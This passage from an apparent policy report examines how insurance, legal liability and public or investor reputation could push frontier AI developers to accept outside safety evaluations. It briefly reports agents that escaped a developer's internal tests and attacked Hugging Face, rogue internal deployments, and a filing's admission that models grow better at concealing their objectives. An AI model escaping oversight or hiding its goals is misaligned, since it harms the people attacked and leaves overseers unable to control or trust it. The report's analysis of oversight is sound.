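Competition between insurers is another worry, because a company that charges too little to cover a rare catastrophe looks successful and can take customers from stricter rivals until the catastrophe happens. Trout therefore favours a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophes, bans pure captives and encourages developers to form a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual. Developers then could not insure themselves or shop around for a lenient underwriter.

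An insurance requirement could also exceed the coverage that anyone is willing to sell, which would amount to a ban. Weil would limit the requirement to amounts that private insurers can pay. If a developer still couldn't afford the premium for a particular practice, Weil would take this as a sign that the practice was too dangerous. That inference holds only if the insurer has estimated the danger fairly well.

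Investors could provide some of the money instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn regular interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. Regulators could require developers to issue such bonds as a condition of a licence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the AIUC report, also suggests bonds and a mutual insurer for the most extreme risks. For less extreme risks from AI agents, policies with limits in the billions could exist by 2030 if the industry cooperates, according to the report.

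### What CSIS proposes

Allen is more concerned that a lack of insurance will hold AI back. In Allen's view, a business that can't insure an activity will often treat it as forbidden, so insurers are regulating AI by withdrawing from it. The CSIS paper recommends four remedies:

1. a national database of AI incidents, with anonymous voluntary reports for routine failures and compulsory reports for severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure
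2. a working group of federal and state officials to limit overbroad exclusions and make insurers declare whether each policy covers AI
3. a government backstop for catastrophic losses, available only after private insurers and the AI industry have paid their share
4. government licences for independent organisations that verify AI systems, along with shared standards for them to apply

The incident database is the least controversial proposal. Even Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will make AI safer, want regulators to require standard incident reports. The database would give underwriters some of the history they lack, and outside evaluators could learn from it too.

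AIUC and its partners have sketched a backstop in which private insurance pays roughly the first $500 million of losses, an industry fund pays the next few tens of billions, and the government pays the rest. With a $20 billion fund, a $30 billion disaster would leave the government paying $9.5 billion. The fund would give each developer a reason to care how its rivals behave. But the government's promise would protect developers from the largest losses, so they may take less care. The AIUC report criticises the American backstop for terrorism insurance on these grounds.

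The fourth proposal would do the most for external oversight, but it involves a conflict of interest because Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, sponsored the research.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the problem may be exaggerated. They argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market should grow as it did for cyber risk. Allen replies that three of the four remedies would help that market develop sooner. Actual exclusions have spread slowly, which gives Abraham and Sharkey some support. Even if they are right, a healthy market for insuring chatbots would not necessarily extend to the companies that train the models.

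### The test applied to insurance

Insurers already make some businesses submit their AI products to outside tests. There seems to be no public example of an insurer demanding an external evaluation from a frontier developer, although the terms of such policies are mostly confidential.

The current insurance market largely does not cover severe AI risks. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and sets of exclusions, and classified one group of threats as outside conventional private insurance altogether. Today's specialist policies mainly cover wrong answers, leaked data and lawsuits.

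Insurance also can't yet make a frontier developer postpone a launch. Discounts are too small, and a rich developer can go without cover. Weil's version of compulsory insurance might change this, because a major new training run would prompt a fresh assessment, and a developer that lost its cover could not legally continue. But the developer could find another insurer unless only one was available. Trout's mutual would meet that condition, but the developers would own it. Each developer would be asking its competitors for permission to launch, and they might refuse in order to protect their own sales, or agree because they expect the same favour later.

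## Legal liability

Courts can make a developer pay for harm its models do to third parties. A developer that fears a large judgment has a reason to let outsiders look for dangers before a model hurts anyone. But the developer also has a reason to keep them out, because a victim's lawyer can use their findings as evidence.

### What a victim has to prove

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. California's general rule makes people and companies pay for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill", as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains. The victim has to show that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury.

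American courts sometimes judge carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company was negligent to skip a precaution if:

**B < P × L**

Under the Hand formula, a developer is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the size of the harm (L) multiplied by how much the precaution would have reduced the chance of that harm (P). Suppose a $600,000 outside test would have removed a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 billion of harm. The test would have prevented $1 million of expected harm, so skipping it was negligent. A developer that paid for the test and acted on the result would have good evidence that it took care.

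Competitors' practices also help determine whether a developer was careless, but they aren't decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although radios were not yet standard on tugs. A developer therefore can't defend itself merely by showing that its rivals also skip outside testing. As more developers accept such testing, one that refuses will look increasingly careless. Liability could therefore strengthen cooperation without a new statute.

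Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. When the defect is in the design, American victims often have to show that a safer design was practical, and an evaluator's results could help them do so. If four of five chatbots passed the same test on conversations about suicide, the maker of the fifth would struggle to argue that a safer design was impractical. Manufacturers must also warn of dangers they knew about or should have discovered. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot counts as a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over a 14-year-old's suicide to proceed.

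Consumer protection laws forbid companies to mislead the public, and a state can enforce them without representing a particular victim. A developer that calls a model safe after an evaluator has privately told it otherwise faces serious legal risk. Advertising "independent testing" could also be misleading if the evaluator had only a few days with the model. But a developer that makes no safety claims gives the state fewer grounds to sue, so these laws do more to discourage false assurances than to encourage testing.

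### When it is cheaper not to know

Testing an AI system affects both the chance that it will injure someone and how a jury will judge the developer if it does.

| What the developer does | Chance of losing a lawsuit | Size of the judgment | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not test | 2% | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Tests and fixes the fault | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Tests and ignores the fault | 2% | $3 billion | $60 million |

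The judgment triples in the last row because American juries can add punitive damages when a company knowingly endangers people. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, the victims of a Ford Pinto fire used Ford's crash tests to show that the company knew the car's fuel tank was vulnerable. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

Testing for the fault and fixing it saves the developer $10 million in expected liability. If doing both costs more than that, the developer has a financial reason not to test.

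Courts can remove this advantage by treating the failure to test as negligent in itself. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held that asbestos manufacturers had a duty to test their products and to know what an expert would know about the dangers. If a jury punished an untested developer as severely as one that ignored a bad result, not testing would also cost the developer $60 million, so it would spend up to $50 million on testing and repairs. This works best when experts agree on which test a careful company would have run. They don't yet agree on how to test for many severe risks, so a developer has some room to argue that it didn't skip any standard test.

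When the developer decides whether to test, it also doesn't yet know what a repair would cost. Suppose the test costs $2 million, and the repair is equally likely to cost $3 million or $100 million. With a $3 million repair, the repair and the remaining liability would total $13 million. With a $100 million repair, they would total $110 million, so the developer would leave the fault unrepaired and accept an expected liability of $60 million. These two outcomes average $36.5 million, and the test raises the expected cost to $38.5 million, nearly twice the cost of not testing.

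Without punitive damages, ignoring the fault would cost only $20 million. The average cost of testing, including the test itself and what follows from it, would fall to $18.5 million, so the developer would choose to test. It would then fix the faults that are cheap to fix and leave the expensive ones. Severe punishment for knowing about a fault can therefore discourage companies from looking for it, unless courts are equally severe with companies that don't look.

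Rules of evidence give developers a little protection. American courts generally don't let a victim prove negligence by pointing to repairs the company made after the accident, since this would discourage repairs. The rule doesn't protect a test report from before the accident. A developer could also commission an evaluation through its lawyers and try to keep the report confidential. This would reduce the legal risk of testing, but the evaluator would lose its freedom to publish.

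### The suits against developers

By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In the best known, *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself alleged that the company had squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to release GPT-4o before a Google launch. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after they sued.

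In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages people to hurt themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built safety protections for children and would keep improving them.

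The public argument already included an outside test by the watchdog group Common Sense Media, which had recently reported that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens, a version OpenAI introduced in August, did not work as intended. The group didn't need OpenAI's cooperation because the product was already on sale, but it would have needed it to test a model that only OpenAI's staff can use.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over that kind of model. The case concerns the experiments that led to the July attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it ran such experiments under strict control, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. California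 alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, which is an activity that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the community. A court can order the company responsible for a nuisance to end it.

*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI had told Bonta's office how often it lost control of agents, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Other developers may conclude that disclosing failures is risky, or equally that they should work to have fewer of them.

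California's case depends partly on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. A plaintiff could argue that METR's finding about small rogue deployments at OpenAI and three other developers gave the company warning, although such a deployment differs from an attack on another company. OpenAI could answer that it joined METR's assessment because it took the danger seriously.

OpenAI will probably also find it hard to blame the agents. A California law in force since January 2026 bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had worried that existing law might not handle such cases.

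| Developer | Who sued | Stage | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Raine family | Filed August 2025 | A teenager's suicide |
| OpenAI | Florida | Filed June 2026 | Alleged dangers of ChatGPT |
| OpenAI | Eight states | Filed October 2026 | Harm to users, safety claims and rogue agents |
| OpenAI | California | Filed November 2026 | Loss of control of agents during testing |
| Character.AI and Google | Several families | Settlement announced January 2026, terms undisclosed | Harm to teenagers, including suicide |
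| Anthropic | Authors | Settled in 2025 for $1.5 billion | Pirated copies of books |
| Meta | Nearly every state | Settled August 2026 for $18 billion | Teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram |

In the two largest settlements, Anthropic paid for downloading pirated books and Meta paid for the effects of its social networks on teenagers. Neither case concerned dangerous AI models, but Meta's matters as a precedent because states used consumer protection laws to win changes to the company's products as well as money. Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar protections, presumably because it didn't want to be the only company bearing the cost.

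None of these cases seems to have depended on an external evaluation of a frontier model. Companies changed their products after some of the cases, as OpenAI did by adding parental controls, but the publicity about each death or hack might have led to the same changes without a lawsuit. OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer, so it made at least some of those improvements before California sued.

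### What a clean audit is worth in court

A safe harbour reduces a company's liability if it meets a stated condition, such as passing an audit. The original version of California's Senate Bill 813, from March 2025, proposed a very generous one. It would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer whose model was certified could have defeated any claim for injury or property damage, except one for intentional misconduct. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

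Legislators weakened the shield and eventually removed it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a revised bill on 9 September 2026, so Weil's description of the bill as a failure is true only of the shield.

| Version | Effect of a certificate or audit on an injury lawsuit |
|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | A complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless the victim shows otherwise |
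| SB 813, as enacted in 2026 | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |
| Connecticut's pilot | The developer can show the jury its verification, but only for the harms it covers |

The presumption of care that the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes may have been worth less than it appears, because the victim in an ordinary negligence case already has to prove carelessness. The presumption would have changed the outcome mainly if it made judges or juries demand stronger proof.

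The enacted law is weaker still. A developer could probably have offered an audit as evidence anyway, so the main benefit is that its lawyers will have less to argue about. The clause, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), refers to the fact that an audit took place under an approved standard and does not distinguish passing from failing, so a victim could presumably cite a failed audit too.

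This law does not require anyone to have an audit. California has until January 2028 to write its criteria for IVOs, the private verifiers it will designate. OpenAI supported the bill and a companion measure that creates a register of AI auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both because they could add to a patchwork of rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

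Connecticut offers a more definite reward. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), from October 2027 the state may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) for a pilot that ends in March 2031. Each applicant proposes which harms it will check for, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure that risk. If the state approves the plan, a developer that passes the IVO's checks can use the result as evidence when a private person sues over one of those harms.

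The developer loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, gave the IVO materially false information, or failed to make a correction the IVO required. The last condition covers a company that tests its model and then ignores the result. IVOs also have to reassess a model after a material change, so a developer can't rely on a certificate for an earlier version.

Under Connecticut's rule, a developer cannot use its verification as evidence in an enforcement case by the attorney general or a state agency. If every state had copied this rule, verification would not have helped OpenAI against any of the ten states that sued it in 2026.

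Suppose verification reduced a developer's chance of losing private lawsuits by a tenth. If its expected liability from those lawsuits was $10 million, it would save $1 million. This would cover an AAL-1 audit but only a very short launch delay.

In Connecticut, courts hearing a discrimination claim over an employer's hiring software may consider whether the employer tested the software for bias, including the quality, recency, scope and results of the tests, according to DCI Consulting's *Connecticut's New AI Law*. A similar rule for frontier developers would give them a reason to buy a thorough audit, since a jury could hear evidence that a cheap one was superficial.

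### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union's revised product liability rules, Directive 2024/2853, apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. The rules don't reward developers for undergoing audits.

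A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the victim presents a plausible case. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if the victim shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A developer could therefore have to disclose an unfavourable evaluation in court, but keeping no useful records could leave it worse off.

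Under these rules, a developer can generally escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect to anyone, but choosing not to look is no defense. European courts also rarely award punitive damages, so a developer has less reason to fear that a test will multiply its liability. In the earlier example, that was enough to make testing worthwhile, but not enough to get the developer to make an expensive repair.

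The directive entitles people to compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to personal property and loss of personal data. Companies can't claim under it, so a business in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws. An audit doesn't count as a defence, so testing helps a developer under this directive mainly by preventing the harm.

### The argument over safe harbours

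Supporters want private verifiers to set technical standards because verifiers understand AI better than legislators do and can update the standards more quickly. A safe harbour gives developers a reason to submit to verification voluntarily. If it shielded them from liability completely, the developer in the earlier example would avoid all $20 million of its expected liability by passing an audit, so it would spend up to that amount on testing and repairs, twice as much as before.

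Once the developer had passed, though, it would have no legal reason to do more. Suppose it could spend another $2 million to cut the remaining risk from 1% to 0.5%. This would prevent $5 million of expected harm, but the shield would protect the developer from paying for that harm anyway. The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected to the original SB 813 on similar grounds, warning that immunity discourages care and leaves injured people to bear the loss. Business groups and lawyers for injured consumers both opposed that version.

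Standards might also be premature. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warns legislators against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify compliance. Industry groups told the legislature that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). They were opposing a bill to regulate auditors, but their description is a good reason not to let an audit decide a lawsuit. If certification were a complete shield, a developer could escape liability for a danger that its certifier never thought to test for.

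Connecticut avoids the worst of these problems by limiting the protection to harms the IVO checked for and leaving the decision to the jury, but this also weakens the incentive. A stronger reward might be justified if audits became reliable enough, but a state would have to judge that reliability before it knew how often certified models caused harm. Connecticut's evaluation of its pilot, due by the end of 2028, could provide some evidence, though accidents and lawsuits will have had little time to occur.

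### The legal risk of agreeing to slow down

A developer that waits for an evaluator's approval would like its competitors to wait too. An agreement among them to wait could violate antitrust law, which forbids competitors from unreasonably restricting competition.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the companies in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed national class. The subscribers argue that an agreed slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described intense competitive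 pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

The plaintiffs must prove there was an agreement, and four executives can publicly support the same idea without promising one another anything. But damages could be high, because successful antitrust plaintiffs collect three times their losses. If ten million subscribers each lost $15 of value, the companies would owe $450 million.

Good intentions might not protect AI developers from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because antitrust law assumes that competition is good for the public and doesn't let an industry decide otherwise. An agreement between developers on testing standards would be easier to defend than one on the pace of research,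 since a shared test can help customers compare products.

Most external oversight involves no agreement between competitors. One company can invite an evaluator in, or delay its own model after a bad result. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to companies slowing down individually or asking the government for regulation. The legal risk arises when several developers promise one another to hold back models until an evaluator approves them. Such a promise would keep careful developers from losing business to careless rivals, so the risk falls on one of the more useful forms of cooperation. Amodei anticipated this in his essay and asked the US government to mediate discussions between developers "or at least enable" them.

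### The three questions in court

Lawsuits against AI developers are increasingly common, but the legal rewards for outside testing have barely begun. Connecticut's pilot doesn't start until October 2027, and California hasn't yet chosen any independent verification organizations (IVOs).

Liability addresses severe risks more directly than customers or insurers do. California is suing over agents that escaped from a developer's internal tests, and some of the October suits against OpenAI seek to restrict self-improving AI unless the company can show that the AI is aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI would presumably need outside evidence to convince a court. However, the threat of damages is still too weak a deterrent for catastrophes that would bankrupt the company.

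Damages would also have to be enormous to make a developer delay a launch. Suppose a test finds a fault, and the delay to fix it would cost $650 million. If the developer would still face $10 million of expected liability after the fix, and a 2% chance of losing in court without it, the judgment would have to exceed $33 billion for the delay to be cheaper. That is nearly twice Meta's settlement. With a 20% chance of losing, the threshold falls to $3.3 billion, so liability is a much stronger deterrent when an accident is likely and victims can easily trace it to the developer.

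A court order could stop a launch no matter how much the delay cost the developer, and judges can act quickly. Judge Lin suspended one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. A state that wanted to block a dangerous model would need convincing evidence before the release, and an evaluator with early access would be one of the few outsiders with such evidence. This makes early access more valuable to the public, but it also gives a developer that expects an unfavorable evaluation another reason to refuse access.

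## Reputation with the public and investors

Users and investors can leave a developer because they suspect it isn't keeping its safety promises, or choose one because an outsider has confirmed that it is. A court can order a developer to change only after someone with a legal claim sues. Developers could therefore attract users and investors by accepting outside checks, even when no contract, insurer or judge requires them.

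### From a safety claim to a lost subscriber

For this to happen, people have to notice a safety claim, believe it, compare it with what rivals offer, and act on it. Most of the effect can be lost over these steps. Suppose a developer with 10 million subscribers, each paying $20 a month, refuses an outside test that a rival accepts. The proportions in the table are invented.

| Step | Proportion who get this far | Subscribers remaining |
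|---|---|---|
| Hear about the refusal | 30% | 3 million |
| Take it as a bad sign | Half of those | 1.5 million |
| Conclude that the rival is safer | A third of those | 500,000 |
| Switch | A tenth of those | 50,000 |

The refusal costs the developer $12 million a year. If everyone who thought the rival safer had switched, it would have cost $120 million.

People notice AI risk more than they used to. On 9 September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention over the following days, which grew when the chief executives of several developers called for a slowdown. But people can hear that AI might be dangerous without learning which companies give evaluators access.

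### What users say and what they do

In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Giving up a chatbot is harder than answering a survey, because users would leave saved conversations behind and might have to accept a weaker model.

Some people acted at the end of February 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI made its own deal. Claude overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US store, and the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day. Both measures reflect a burst of activity, not lasting use. OpenAI reported about 900 million weekly users at the time, so a million departures would have been about 0.1% of the total.

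The users who switched were reacting to surveillance and autonomous weapons, not to outside testing. The comparison was also unusually easy, because two well-known companies had given the same customer opposite answers within days. Outside evaluations seldom offer such a contrast. METR's joint assessment in early 2026 let any company drop out silently, so the public might never have learned which companies had refused.

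The scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, is less encouraging. Around the start of 2026, people used it to make sexualised images from photographs of real women and, in some cases, children. In mid-January the social network X stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation, so governments probably influenced the change more than departing users did. Many people also use Grok through X, and leaving a social network is harder than deleting an app.

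Investors did not pull out of xAI either. The company announced a $20 billion funding round on 6 January, while the scandal was in the news, although most of the investors had presumably committed their money earlier.

Revenue is the best available evidence for the summer. *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for the first half of the year, and Mowshowitz gives those for the third quarter.

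| 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth over three months | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | – | Pentagon dispute begins |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | Pentagon moves work to rival models |
| July to September | $16.8 billion | 45% | OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face; Coxon resigns |

Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI and others in the quarter of the July attack. It should have gained if users had punished OpenAI for the attack. Mowshowitz does not mention safety in his explanation and blames the relative quality of Anthropic's models: people disliked several versions of Claude Opus, Fable had its data retention problem, and OpenAI's new Astra model was impressive.

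Revenue is an imprecise measure of public opinion, though. More than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over a year, and a bank with a contract cannot react to the news as quickly as a student with a monthly subscription. Anthropic might also have grown even more slowly if OpenAI's reputation had been undamaged. Still, the figures show that any reward for safety was smaller than the penalty for a disappointing model.

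### Grades and growth

The public can compare AI developers using the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Outside reviewers assign the grades. OpenAI scored highest in risk assessment, partly because it worked with a range of external testers. A developer can therefore earn a better grade by allowing outside testing, which is one of the few direct links between outside checks and public reputation.

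Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The three companies that failed were xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral, which came last.

The grades do not predict growth very well. Anthropic had the highest score in the previous edition, in December 2025, and its revenue in the next six months was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025, which fits the hopeful view that good grades help a company grow. But American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models during the same year, regardless of their makers' grades. SpaceX, the rocket company that had absorbed xAI, even held the record for the largest initial public offering (IPO) until Anthropic broke it, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). SpaceX's investors were also investing in rockets and satellites, so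 its success is weak evidence of how they saw xAI's safety record.

A low grade may also reflect a disagreement about what safety requires. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models, whose users can add their own controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). A business that accepts this argument can consider the Index and still choose the company with the lowest grade.

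### What a public listing does to a safety claim

Investors have a legal remedy that users mostly lack. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy those shares can recover losses if the document misstated a material fact or left out one that investors needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

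A separate rule against fraud, Rule 10b-5, extends beyond the filing to blog posts, interviews and safety reports, but investors must prove that the company lied knowingly or recklessly. The rule also covers private share sales, but a listing creates millions of potential plaintiffs and a daily share price for measuring their losses.

Courts and regulators have applied these rules to statements about safety. An explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, and shareholders sued over the company's earlier boasts about its safety record. Massey's new owner settled for $265 million. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes.

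Warning investors about a risk doesn't necessarily protect a company if the problem has already occurred. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with a suit against Alphabet, Google's parent, for describing security failures as a possibility when it allegedly knew that one had already happened. A developer may therefore face a similar suit if it warns investors that its agents "could" evade monitoring after an evaluator has told it that they do.

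Suppose a developer raises $81 billion, as Anthropic did, and conceals an evaluator's finding to avoid a launch delay that would cost $650 million. If the finding later comes out and the shares fall 20% below the offer price, investors could claim up to about $16 billion. At that amount, concealment would lose money on average if the chance of discovery exceeded 4%.

A developer can disclose an outside evaluator's adverse finding and still launch on schedule, since securities law punishes false statements, not dangerous products. It can also say less about safety. Courts usually treat "we take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead anyone, whereas investors could check the claim "an outside evaluator approves every model before release" and sue if it were false. Lawyers will tend to prefer the vaguer statement, but a good result from an outside check would make the specific one safer to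 publish.

Before Anthropic filed, the website The State of AI predicted that the company would soon face consequences for candor that had until then carried none. The site wrote that if the filing discussed extinction as frankly as Anthropic's own staff do, every plaintiff's lawyer could quote it, but that playing down the danger would contradict a senior safety researcher who had spoken publicly.

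### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the length of the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. In that section, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern.

Some of the warnings bear directly on oversight. Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. The models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and Nolan quotes the company's admission that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result." *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) highlights another passage, in which Anthropic warns that it might not notice a sharp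 acceleration in its own progress until afterwards. Investors who take these passages seriously have a good reason to want external oversight.

After a close reading, Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. It mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally, but wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. The filing also presents AI that improves AI as central to the business, and claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without such AI.

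Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has rules for selecting external reviewers and for the timing and extent of their access. Such reviews evidently did not deter investors. It would have been much harder to persuade investors to accept a promise to hold back a model while competitors released theirs.

Anthropic's IPO filing also presents a reputation for safety as a possible liability, warning that the company's views could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Investors had little reason to dismiss the warning as boilerplate after the Pentagon dispute.

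Outside shareholders could not make Anthropic put more or less weight on safety by voting. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on other matters put to shareholders, including the choice of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

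Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, investors who hold at least $2 million of a listed company's shares can sue if directors fail to balance these interests. The people affected cannot sue to enforce this duty, and judges give directors wide discretion. Investors can still sell their shares, but a falling share price puts less pressure on managers when nobody can vote them out.

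Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little information for anyone but investors. He proposes a second prospectus covering risks to the public. Securities law requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors, so an outside evaluator would be a natural choice to check the second prospectus.

Investors also had less to compare than they might have expected. In June 2026, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios) said OpenAI would probably have made its own S-1 public by the time Anthropic priced its shares. Anthropic became the first company devoted entirely to AI to go public, and OpenAI will not face the same strict liability to public investors until it sells them shares.

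### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

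According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the organisers' supporting charges were that Anthropic pitched self-improvement to investors as an advantage, in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index.

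The signatories disliked Anthropic for very different reasons. Some want AI development to stop, while others want it to go as fast as possible and resent Anthropic's support for regulation. A co-founder of xAI also signed. The list shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but not that the signatories agree on what a safe AI company would do. The statement does not mention outside evaluation, so Anthropic received neither credit for giving METR access nor blame for redacting METR's findings.

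Anthropic had answered a similar attack a month earlier, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked why anyone should trust the company after it secretly circulated draft legislation to lawmakers. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a responsible developer at the frontier raises standards for others, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article.

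The statement had no visible effect on the offering. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest IPO ever (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, while US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

The statement is a poor test of whether investors care about safety, because it came too late to influence most of the orders and investors had known about its main complaints for weeks or months. A new fact, such as an evaluator's finding that Anthropic had misdescribed its safeguards, might have moved the price. The organisers did show that a list of famous names alone is not enough to move it.

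### Marketing, or a way to get caught?

The charge that visible safety efforts are marketing has some merit. Anthropic benefits from its reputation for safety, and a company can describe itself as careful whether or not it is. MIT Technology Review called Anthropic's public messaging a master class in "narrative capture".

A claim used for marketing can still constrain the company that makes it, if outsiders are likely to expose a false one. A careless developer that cares only about profit will avoid a false claim if:

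**chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from the claim**

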